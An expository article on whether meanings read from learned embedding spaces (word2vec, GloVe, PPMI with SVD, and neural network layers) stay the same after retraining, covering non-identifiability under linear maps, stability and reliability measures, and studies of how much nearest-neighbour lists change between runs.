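# Do interpretations of learned vector spaces survive retraining?

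## How meaning is read from vectors, and what changes when a model is retrained

An embedding is a vector, usually a list of tens to hundreds of numbers, that a trained machine-learning model assigns to a word or other item. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and researchers read meaning from the resulting geometry. For example, they look at which words lie close together, whether "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", or how far a word has moved between texts from 1900 and texts from 2000. Training usually involves randomness, so someone who retrains the same model on the same text gets different numbers and may reach different conclusions.

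### From text to vectors

The methods all assume that words that often occur in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Word Embeddings* (Rettenmeier, 2020) traces this idea to linguists of the 1950s. A word's context here means the words within a few positions of it.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the best-known method in the word2vec software. The program gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the word in focus (w) and one for when it is a neighbour (c), and starts from random numbers. It then moves through the text. For each focus word and each word near it, the program draws k "noise" words at random from the vocabulary and nudges the vectors so as to raise

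log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · n)

Here w · c is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), n stands for the vector of each noise word in turn, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Raising this sum pulls the focus word's vector toward those of the words that occurred beside it and away from those of the noise words. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 noise words for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They also randomly drop each occurrence of a frequent word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up a thousandth of the text loses about 90% of its occurrences.

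*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) first goes through the corpus once and fills a table X with the number of times each word occurs near each other word. Ratios based on these counts reflect meaning. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio for "fashion", which has little to do with either, was 0.96. Starting from random values, GloVe then fits vectors so that w · c, plus one adjustable constant for each of the two words, comes close to log X. It minimises the squared error, giving rare pairs less weight.

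An older method needs no neural network. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose a text has 10,000 word-context pairs, with "ice" as the word in 100 of them and "solid" as the context in 50. By chance, the two would occur together 0.5 times. If they occur together 5 times, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Positive PMI (PPMI) replaces negative values with zero. Each word then has a row of values as long as the vocabulary, and singular value decomposition (SVD) compresses each row to a few hundred numbers with the least possible squared error overall. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) compared this method with SGNS and GloVe and found no consistent winner once all of them could use similar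 settings. This is not very surprising, because SGNS reaches its optimum when w · c equals the PMI of the two words minus log k, which means it factorises nearly the same table.

All three methods produce static embeddings, meaning one fixed vector per word, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that takes deposits share a vector. ELMo and BERT, two neural language models from 2018, instead compute contextual representations, as do large language models. A contextual representation is a vector that depends on the whole input, so it differs between the two uses of "bank". Rettenmeier notes that contextual representations had overtaken static ones on most tasks by 2020, but that static embeddings remained in wide use for measuring changes of meaning. More recently, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors and recommend them where data or computing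 power is scarce and where interpretability matters. Much of the evidence on retraining from before 2025 concerns static embeddings, partly because it is feasible to train a small model fifty times but not a large language model.

### Closeness

Researchers usually measure how alike two words are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In an invented example, four words have vectors of length 5: "river" (4, 3), "stream" (3, 4), "lake" (5, 0) and "invoice" (−3, 4). The similarity of "river" to "stream" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, to "lake" 20/25 = 0.80, and to "invoice" 0, so its nearest neighbours are "stream", "lake" and "invoice", in that order. If a second training run moves "stream" to (0, 5)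 and the other vectors stay the same, the similarity of "stream" to "river" falls to 0.60 and "lake" becomes the nearest neighbour of "river".

Real lists of nearest neighbours can look impressive. On its GloVe project page, the Stanford NLP Group includes "frogs", "toad", "litoria" and "rana" among the nearest neighbours of "frog". The last two are genera of frogs.

### Part of a system, or evidence about a corpus

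How much a reshuffled list matters depends on what the vectors are for. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, contrast two uses. Engineers feed embeddings into a larger system, train them on as much text as they can get, and care little where it came from. Historians and social scientists train them on a particular body of text, such as the opinions of a single appeals court, and treat the distances as evidence of how its writers associated words. Such a corpus is often small, and researchers cannot enlarge it. An engineer would try to remove an association between an occupation and a gender that a sociologist would report as a finding.

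Engineers judge a system by its score over many cases, and two spaces that differ in detail may get similar scores. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) reports benchmark averages between 63.5 and 63.6 for three seeds of a text-embedding model adapted to African languages. This is a mild test because the adaptation started from an already trained model. Scores varied more when Rettenmeier trained fastText, a relative of word2vec that builds vectors from pieces of words, 128 times on reshuffled copies of Wikipedia. Accuracy on analogy questions ("man is to woman as king is to what?") ranged from under 39 to over 47 per cent in Finnish, but only from 73.7 to 74.8 per cent in English, where the corpus was far larger. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) examines how this instability affects finished systems such as sentiment classifiers.

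An engineer can test each run and keep one that works, but a historian has no known answers to test against, because the list of neighbours is itself the result. In *Bad Company*, Hellrich and Hahn (2016) trained a model three times with identical settings and got a different closest neighbour for "romantic" each time.

### What can differ between runs

Chance enters the three methods at different points.

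| What differs | SGNS | GloVe | PPMI with SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Random | Random | None |
| Order of examples | Order of the text matters | Order of the text does not matter; the program shuffles the table of counts | No effect |
| Random sampling of words | Noise words, dropped frequent words, width of the context | None in the fitting | Only if the software drops words or varies the context at random |
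| Documents included | Matters | Matters | Matters |
| Settings | Matter | Matter | Matter |

SGNS is the most exposed to variation between training runs, because it updates its vectors as it passes through the text, so earlier documents can have more influence. Hellrich and Hahn regard PPMI with SVD as free of this problem in principle, but in practice it depends on the software. The version Antoniak and Mimno used drops frequent words at random, and its similarities varied more than those of any other method they tried. Some fast SVD programs also add randomness.

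Besides chance, the vectors depend on settings that researchers choose, such as the number of dimensions, the width of the context, the number of passes through the text, and the number of noise words. These settings can easily matter more than the choice of method. Levy and colleagues found that changing a single setting often improved performance more than switching to a better algorithm or a larger corpus. So when two published studies disagree about a word, the random seed is one possible cause, and different settings are another.

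Retraining on identical data shows how much of a result comes from chance inside the algorithm, and retraining on a new sample shows how much depends on which documents happened to be in the collection. Antoniak and Mimno tested both by training on the same documents in a constant order, on the same documents in shuffled order, and on bootstrap samples, which draw documents from the collection with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. A fully deterministic method would give the same result every time it was retrained on identical data, but a word's list of neighbours could still depend on one long court case.

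Researchers have disagreed about whether to train on samples of a corpus. Hellrich and Hahn advise against it because they saw extremely low agreement between samples. Antoniak and Mimno argue for measuring this variation, since the corpus is itself only a sample of what its writers might have written. Each position suits a different kind of claim. Leaving documents out throws away information if the claim is only about those documents. But stability on a fixed set of documents is not enough to support a claim about the people who wrote them or the language of a period.

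### Why a fixed seed does not help

Computers generate random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, if the software allows it. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) reports that the original fastText library had no option for a seed and that the GloVe code needed a small change to accept one. Repeatable runs let a colleague check the code and let an experimenter vary one source of randomness while keeping the others fixed.

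Fixing the random seed does not make the result reliable. If ten seeds would give ten different neighbour lists for a word, fixing the seed at 123 produces the same list every time, but that list is still only one of ten, and nothing in the training text favours 123 over 124. Hellrich and Hahn call the gain "faux reliability", useful only for testing, and Rettenmeier makes the same argument. Ready-made vectors have the same problem, and Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, apply the phrase "fixed randomness" to them. Carlson and colleagues published the seeds for their new GloVe vectors, 123 and 2024, which is good documentation. But if a hundred studies download the same file, they share one run, so their agreement about a word's neighbours does not amount to a hundred confirmations. A fixed seed can also hide variation from people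 who do not know the seed is set. Antoniak and Mimno found one in the PPMI code and had to remove it to see any variation on a fixed corpus.

### Stability, reliability and validity

Stability is how little a quantity changes from run to run. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures the stability of neighbour lists as the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two runs share. If two runs share four of the ten, the word's stability is 40 per cent.

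Reliability sets that change against the differences a researcher wants to detect. van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, take the term from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. For them it is the degree to which differences in scores reflect differences between the things measured and not random error. In the simplest case it is a ratio:

reliability = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from run to run)

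Suppose the gender scores of a set of occupations have a standard deviation of 0.10, and retraining adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Reliability is then 0.0100/(0.0100 + 0.0004), or about 0.96. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.02, the same noise would leave them equally stable, but reliability would fall to 0.5, meaning that half the observed variance would be noise.

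Whether a difference between seeds counts as error depends on the claim. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that when bias scores differ between seeds, the measure may be noisy, or the runs may have learned different amounts of bias. Either explanation weakens a claim about the corpus. But someone auditing one model that people use wants to know about a real difference, and should not average it out across seeds.

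A measure is valid if it captures what it is said to capture, and more training runs cannot establish that. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested a measure that scores a word by its average cosine similarity to female words ("she", "woman") minus its average similarity to male words ("he", "man"). With both SGNS and GloVe trained on Wikipedia, frequent words tended to show a male bias. The team then shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so no stereotype remains. They repeated the shuffling and retraining five times and averaged the scores. Male bias still grew with frequency, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences.

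An accident of one run would probably not survive that averaging. The pattern is repeatable, but it does not measure stereotypes. Valentini and colleagues suspect that the scores reflect the unequal frequencies of the gendered words, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that plain cosine similarities also depended on word frequency after shuffling. Valentini and colleagues also computed a bias score directly from co-occurrence counts, without embeddings. That score showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

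## What the training objective fixes and what it leaves arbitrary

For each of SGNS, GloVe and SVD, infinitely many sets of vectors fit the same text equally well, and these sets can differ in which words are close together. How much this matters for retraining in practice depends on which of these solutions training reaches.

### Different spaces with the same fit

Write the word vectors as the columns of a matrix V and the context vectors as the rows of a matrix U. The product UV then contains the dot product of every context vector with every word vector. The objectives of SGNS and GloVe depend on the vectors only through these dot products (GloVe also has its constants for each word), and SVD likewise looks for the product UV closest to its table. Now take any invertible matrix C, meaning one whose effect another matrix, C⁻¹, undoes. Replacing V with CV and U with UC⁻¹ changes both sets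 of vectors but not their product:

(UC⁻¹)(CV) = UV

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, conclude that the word embeddings V are not identifiable. The training objective determines them only up to an invertible linear map, however much training text there is.

This is a problem for anyone reading meaning from distances, because it can change which word is nearest. Suppose a word has the vector v = (1, 0.8) and two other words have a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The cosine of v with a is 0.781 and with b 0.625, so a is the nearer neighbour. Stretching the second axis by 3 gives v = (1, 2.4) and b = (0, 3) and leaves a unchanged. The cosines become 0.385 and 0.923, so b is now nearer. Dividing the second coordinate of every context vector by 3 keeps all the word-context dot products the same, so the objective has the same value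 for both versions. For example, the context vector (2, 1.5) becomes (2, 0.5), and its dot product with v is still 3.2.

Some maps do no harm to cosines. A rotation or reflection keeps all lengths and angles, and multiplying every vector by the same number changes the lengths but not the angles. Every other linear map changes at least some cosines. Carrington and colleagues count how much freedom that leaves. C has d² entries, where d is the number of dimensions. Rotations use up d(d − 1)/2 dimensions of this freedom and uniform scaling uses up one, so

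d² − d(d − 1)/2 − 1 = d(d + 1)/2 − 1

dimensions remain that change cosines but not the fit. In the plane there are two, namely how strongly to stretch and in which direction. In a space of 300 dimensions, a common size for word embeddings, there are 45,149.

Carrington and colleagues tested how this freedom affects scores on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs with human similarity ratings. They multiplied ready-made 300-dimensional vectors by random matrices of the kind that changes cosines, then compared the resulting cosines with the ratings. The scores varied a great deal over 1,000 random matrices. They also searched for the stretch of each axis that gave the best score, which raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe and from 0.700 to 0.797 for word2vec. These gains are too optimistic because, as the team acknowledges, tuning 300 numbers on the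 same 353 pairs used for scoring invites overfitting. Still, they are almost as large as the original gap between GloVe and word2vec, so a study that ranks two methods by such a test may be partly comparing arbitrary choices of axes.

### Which claims survive which maps

A quantity is invariant under a map if the map doesn't change it. Sorting claims by invariance shows which ones the training objective can support.

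| Claim | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Stretching single axes | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 17 stands for gender | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The cosine of "nurse" and "woman" is 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Lake" is among the ten nearest neighbours of "river" | Yes | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| A flat boundary separates animals from tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

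A single coordinate can lose its meaning under rotation, which mixes the coordinates. Rotation preserves cosines and the bias scores built from them, so researchers can align two runs with orthogonal Procrustes, a method that finds the best rotation, without changing any cosine within either run. Neighbour lists are slightly more robust than cosines. They depend only on the order of the similarities, so they can stay the same under a mild stretch that changes every value.

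Two groups of vectors are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them. Every invertible linear map preserves this property because the boundary can move with the vectors. In the example above, the line y = x separates a from b, and v lies on the same side as a. After the stretch, the line becomes y = 3x and still separates a from b. The vector v moves to (1, 2.4) and stays on the same side as a, even though its nearest neighbour is now b.

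Separability is sturdy, but it can be a very weak claim. In 300 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide almost any 300 words into any two groups, including meaningless ones. Separability is informative only when there are many more words than dimensions, or when the boundary also classifies new words correctly.

The table covers only maps that leave the fit unchanged. Two real runs usually also differ in their fit, because training stops before reaching an optimum and random sampling affects what each run learns. So a claim must have a "yes" in the last column to hold across all equally good solutions, but a "yes" does not guarantee that the claim will survive retraining.

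### Recommender systems and neural networks

The argument applies to other learned vectors too. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines simple recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. The paper compares two common forms of regularisation, which adds a penalty on large numbers to the training objective. One penalises the size of the product of the two matrices that define these vectors, and the other penalises each matrix separately.

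A one-coordinate example shows the difference between penalizing the product and penalizing each factor separately. Suppose the product should be 6. The pairs 1 × 6 and 2 × 3 fit equally well and incur the same penalty on the product. A penalty on the sum of squares is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second, and reaches its minimum of 12 when both numbers equal √6. Steck and colleagues show that in many dimensions, the penalty on the product allows each axis to be rescaled independently, whereas the separate penalties allow only rotations, which don't change cosines.

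The freedom to stretch the axes can produce absurd results. If the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted stretching makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so each item is similar only to itself, yet the model's predictions don't change. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and fitted a model with 50 dimensions. Three ways of stretching that model's axes, none of them extreme, gave very different results about which items were alike.

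Separate penalties make the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting scale is the best one for measuring similarity of meaning. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts their result for models trained on dot products but proposes a different remedy, holding the vectors at length 1 during training. Stretching an axis would then generally break the constraint. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because cosine similarity already divides by the lengths.

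Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the argument to activations inside neural networks. In physics, "gauge freedom" means that a description can change without changing anything observable. Cain multiplied the activations in a network's last hidden layer by an invertible matrix, and multiplied the weights of the classifier applied to them by the matrix's inverse. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average. About eight of an input's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

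A small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, lost a similar number of neighbours. Cain then varied the condition number, which is the matrix's largest stretch in any direction divided by its smallest. At 1, the matrix was a rotation and the cosines did not change. At 20, the nearest neighbour changed for 37 per cent of the inputs. The angles between feature directions can change in the same way, so steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to a network's activations to alter its behaviour, are also ambiguous.

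Cain suggests fixing the coordinates by whitening, which rescales the space until the activations vary equally in all directions. If two spaces differ only by an invertible linear map, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation, so their cosines agree. Carrington and colleagues proposed a similar constraint for word embeddings, VVᵀ = I. This removes the ambiguity by convention, but it also stretches weak directions more than strong ones, whether they carry meaning or noise. In Cain's digit network, the variance ranged from 0.015 in the weakest direction to 36.6 in the strongest, so whitening stretches the weakest about 49 times as much as the strongest. A unique answer also doesn't necessarily match human judgement better. When Carrington and colleagues imposed their constraint, the WordSim-353 score rose from 0.601 to 0.641 for GloVe but fell from 0.700 to 0.645 for word2vec.

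### How much of the freedom training uses

Cain inserted the matrices by hand, and Carrington and colleagues drew theirs at random, so neither experiment shows that retraining would produce such changes. An objective may permit a huge range of solutions while training reaches only a few.

The clearest case is PPMI with SVD, which finds a set of axes and a strength for each one. Researchers can assign these strengths to the word vectors, to the context vectors, or partly to both, and the product UV stays the same. The objective therefore doesn't determine how much each axis is stretched. Software that always applies the same rule still gives the same vectors on every run, so the cosines are repeatable even though they depend on a convention. Carrington and colleagues found that stretching the axes by powers of these strengths, as researchers often do to improve scores, worked no better than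 using powers of arbitrary numbers. Non-identifiability can therefore make runs disagree, and it can also make a result arbitrary when all runs agree.

For methods that start from random numbers, the starting values and the optimiser narrow the choice. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of training that moves downhill in infinitely small steps. Let G be the slope of the loss with respect to the product UV. Then U changes at the rate −GVᵀ and V at the rate −UᵀG. It follows that UᵀU and VVᵀ both change at the rate

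−(UᵀGVᵀ + VGᵀU)

so the difference between them, UᵀU − VVᵀ, keeps its starting value throughout training. With one coordinate, this means that u² − v² stays constant. If training starts from u = 0.1 and v = 0.2 and the product should be 6, it ends near u = 2.446 and v = 2.453, although 1 × 6 would fit just as well.

Training that starts from small numbers therefore ends with UᵀU and VVᵀ almost equal, even without an explicit penalty, and exact equality would leave only rotations free. This is a good reason to expect less stretching between runs than the objective allows. But the proof for steps of finite size covers plain gradient descent on a squared error with steps that shrink over time, not word2vec's updates from sampled words or optimisers such as Adam that adjust the step for each coordinate. Carrington and colleagues found that the original GloVe vectors scored better on WordSim-353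 than most of their randomly stretched versions, which also suggests, though only weakly, that training does not pick a solution at random. However, a random stretch can shrink some coordinates almost to nothing, and that alone could lower the scores.

A more direct test is to train a network twice and see what kind of map aligns the two spaces. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, did this for several pairs of models with the same architecture and training data. They measured the average distance remaining between matching representations after alignment, as a share of the width of the space.

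| Pair of runs | Best reordering of coordinates | Best rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For these two pairs, the general linear map did only slightly better than the rotation, and some of that improvement is automatic because a linear map has more numbers to adjust. It would have done far better if the runs had differed mainly by stretches. A substantial error remained even after the best linear map, so the runs also differed in ways that no linear map can explain. For two other pairs in the same experiment, the linear map cut the remaining error much more, from 0.109 to 0.036 and from 0.104 to 0.048. Real runs can therefore differ by stretches that change cosines, but how much seems to vary from model to model.

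Nelson and colleagues also offer a reason why rotations might often be enough. Suppose two runs produce the same outputs, and the part of the network between a hidden layer and the output roughly preserves distances. Then distances in the hidden layer must be close to distances between outputs in both runs, so the two hidden layers can differ by little more than a rotation or a shift. They tested this on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, by controlling how much the reconstructing half could distort distances. Runs agreed more closely when there was less distortion.

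### Nonlinearities make some coordinates special

Cain's trick works because the classifier after the hidden layer is linear, so its weights can absorb the inverse matrix. Most layers instead pass each unit's value through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This rules out most rotations. For example, ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). If the vectors are first rotated by 90 degrees, they become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No later matrix can reproduce the original behaviour, because it would have to undo the rotation by sending these two different vectors to the same place without losing anything else.

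*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for each nonlinearity, the matrices that can be applied before it with the same effect as some matrix applied after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only matrices that reorder the units and rescale each one by a positive factor qualify. With the sigmoid, the S-shaped function in the SGNS objective, only reorderings do. The sigmoid doesn't impose this restriction in SGNS, because SGNS applies it to the finished dot product and not to each coordinate.

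In a ReLU layer, the meaning of a single coordinate is no longer arbitrary, apart from its position in the list and its scale. Cosines are still arbitrary, because ReLU permits the same kind of stretch that changed the nearest neighbour in the example. Godfrey and colleagues found some support for the claim about coordinates in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Single units were easier to interpret than rotated combinations of units, and this advantage disappeared in versions of the network without a nonlinearity at the place they examined. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, repeats their advice to compare networks with measures that ignore the changes the nonlinearity permits.

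Separately trained networks differ by more than the order of their units. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another trained from a different seed. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling of units at the join, accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent at most layers. That is a good match for such a restricted map, but a general linear map did clearly better. The symmetries of the architecture therefore explain part of the difference between runs, and some of the rest involves mixing units in ways that no exact symmetry of the network permits.

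### When the outputs determine the representations

Linear maps can change a learned space without changing the fit. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for a large family of models, spaces that give exactly the same outputs can differ only by a linear map. This rules out nonlinear distortions, which can destroy linear separability. Models in this family, which includes language models such as GPT-2, turn an input x, such as the preceding text, into a vector f(x), assign a vector g(y) to each possible output y, such as the next word, and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)).

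The proof is short. For two outputs y and z, the difference between their log probabilities is

log p(y|x) − log p(z|x) = (g(y) − g(z)) · f(x)

because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels. Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. Then (g′(y) − g′(z)) · f′(x) must equal (g(y) − g(z)) · f(x). If the vectors have M dimensions, choose M pairs of outputs and write the differences between their g vectors as the columns of a matrix L, and those of the second model as the columns of L′. This gives L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

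f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x)

and the same matrix connects the two representations for every input. This is linear identifiability. The condition that L and L′ be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models usually have plenty, since GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens and its vectors have far fewer dimensions.

The theorem allows the representations to differ by any invertible linear map, but not by a nonlinear one, so linear separability is preserved while cosines and neighbour lists can change. It covers only the last representation before the output, and it assumes unlimited data and perfect training. To see what happens without these conditions, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for pairs of directions, one in each space, along which the two representations vary together. The average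 correlation is 1 if one space is an invertible linear map of the other. In models that learned to match patches of CIFAR-10 images, the average correlation rose with more training, more data and larger networks. In GPT-2, the last layers of the four published models agreed better than earlier layers did. Those four models differ in size, however, so this comparison provides little evidence about retraining one model.

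Two training runs never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close while no linear map aligns their representations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical and is closely tied to the loss that language models minimise.

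In two dimensions, their construction places the output vectors of the classes around a circle, and the inputs of each class form a cluster near that class's vector. A second model has the classes in a different order around the circle, and each cluster moves with its class. Both models give the correct class the highest probability. If all the output vectors are made longer, both models give the correct class nearly all the probability. They then differ only in how they divide the remainder among the wrong classes, which hardly affects the KL divergence. The clusters don't move, so their order still differs between the models. When the team simulated such a pair and raised the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001 or below.

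This pair is artificial, so the team also retrained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. A researcher might have concluded from the first run that the network had learned to group vehicles together, but the second run would have contradicted this.

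The two runs do not quite illustrate the theorem, though, because their predictions differed noticeably (a KL divergence of about 1.1), even though they were equally good. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, and a cluster on a circle can have only two immediate neighbours. Some of the geometry did recur, as trucks and automobiles were neighbours in every retraining. In a separate experiment with artificial data and up to 20 seeds per setting, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks agreed more closely in both their outputs and their representations. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations but leaves open whether large networks usually learn similar ones.

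*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models' logits are close enough on average, their representations must be close to linear maps of each other. Logits are the raw scores f(x) · g(y) before the model converts them to probabilities. A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no output has a very low probability, and the bound gets looser as the lowest probability shrinks. With 50,000 possible tokens, the lowest probability is at most 1 in 50,000. Even in that best case, a KL divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of more than 20,000, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

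The difference shows up in distillation, in which a "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher". The team trained teachers to recognise 33 classes of birds and to encode attributes such as crest colour, so that a linear classifier could read the attributes from the representations. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities by minimising KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher did, but a linear classifier could recover the attributes from them barely better than chance. Students that matched the logits kept much more of this information. Matching the teacher's performance on the main task therefore did not guarantee that the attributes stayed linearly separable, although linear separability survives every invertible map. Retraining is a milder test, because a retrained model is trained on the same labels as the original, whereas the students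 were never trained on the attribute labels.

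## Do a word's nearest neighbours stay the same?

When someone trains the same model twice on the same text, a word usually keeps some of its nearest neighbours and loses others. In published tests, the average share kept ranges from less than 20 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the method and on which words the researchers count. A changed list does not always require a new interpretation, because the new neighbours may mean much the same as the old ones.

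### Comparing the lists

Neighbour overlap compares two runs. If N₁(w) and N₂(w) are the sets of the k nearest neighbours of a word w in the two runs, then

overlap(w) = |N₁(w) ∩ N₂(w)| / k

Here ∩ denotes the words in both sets, and the vertical bars denote how many there are. With more than two runs, researchers usually average the overlap over all pairs.

Hellrich and Hahn trained three models per setting and used a stricter measure, r@n, which counts only the neighbours that all three runs have in common:

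r@n = (1/(t × n)) Σ |N₁(w) ∩ N₂(w) ∩ N₃(w)|

The sum covers all t words in the vocabulary, and each set now holds the n nearest neighbours. At n = 1, the measure is the share of words for which all three runs agree on the nearest neighbour. Hellrich and Hahn call the measure reliability, but it measures stability, since it doesn't compare the changes between runs with the differences between words.

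Neither measure needs alignment, because rotating a space does not change its neighbour lists. The two spaces can even have different numbers of dimensions.

*Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* lists the ten nearest neighbours of "international" in three word2vec models trained on the same 28,161 sentences of arts coverage from the *New York Times*. The three pairs of models shared four, three and five neighbours, so the average overlap was 40 per cent. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists, so r@10 for this word would be 20 per cent. Some studies instead use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. For two lists of ten that share four words, it is 4/16, or 25 per cent. These three figures describe about the same amount of change, so comparisons between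 studies are easy to misread. All three are far above chance, because two random lists of ten from this corpus's vocabulary of 10,508 words would share about 0.01 words on average.

### How much the lists change

Hellrich and Hahn used English fiction and German texts from Google Books, which supplies them as five-word sequences. For each corpus, they trained three SGNS models with identical settings and measured the models' agreement on a word's nearest neighbour after one, five and ten epochs (passes through the text). They also measured accuracy as the rank correlation between the models' word similarities and human ratings.

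| Corpus | Five-word sequences (millions) | r@1 after 1 epoch | After 5 | After 10 | Accuracy after 1, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction, 1900–1904 | 143 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45, 0.51, 0.51 |
| English fiction, 2005–2009 | 4,658 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.57 |
| German, 1900–1904 | 135 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.45, 0.56, 0.56 |
| German, 2005–2009 | 546 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51, 0.54, 0.54 |

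In the older English fiction, the three runs agreed on the nearest neighbour for only 11 per cent of words after one epoch and 40 per cent after ten, although their accuracy scores were almost identical. Between the fifth and tenth epochs, agreement rose from 33 to 40 per cent while the score stayed at 0.51. A researcher who checked only the benchmark would not have seen that the neighbour lists were unstable. Comparing longer lists does not solve the problem, since agreement was similar for any number of neighbours up to 50.

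Other tests found less change. Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018), in *Predicting Word Embeddings Variability*, trained SGNS five times on each of three corpora of about 100 million words: the British National Corpus, papers on computational linguistics, and papers on biology. On average, 16 to 18 per cent of a word's 25 nearest neighbours differed between two runs, but the figure for individual words ranged from 0 to 68 per cent.

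*Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* compared five seeds per method on four corpora of 41 to 49 million words. After 30 epochs, the overlap was around 90 per cent for fastText but below 60 per cent for GloVe and for CBOW, the variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its context. Part of the difference from Pierrejean and Tanguy's result is probably due to the choice of words, since they left out words with fewer than 100 occurrences and this study kept words with as few as five. The two studies also differ in corpora, training settings and version of word2vec, so it is unclear how much the rare words contribute.

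fastText's high overlap may reflect similar spelling rather than more meaningful neighbours. Words with similar spellings share pieces, and therefore part of their vectors, in every run, which could keep them close together whether or not they are related in meaning. fastText gave the most stable neighbours for 63 per cent of the vocabulary, GloVe for 24 per cent and word2vec for 13 per cent.

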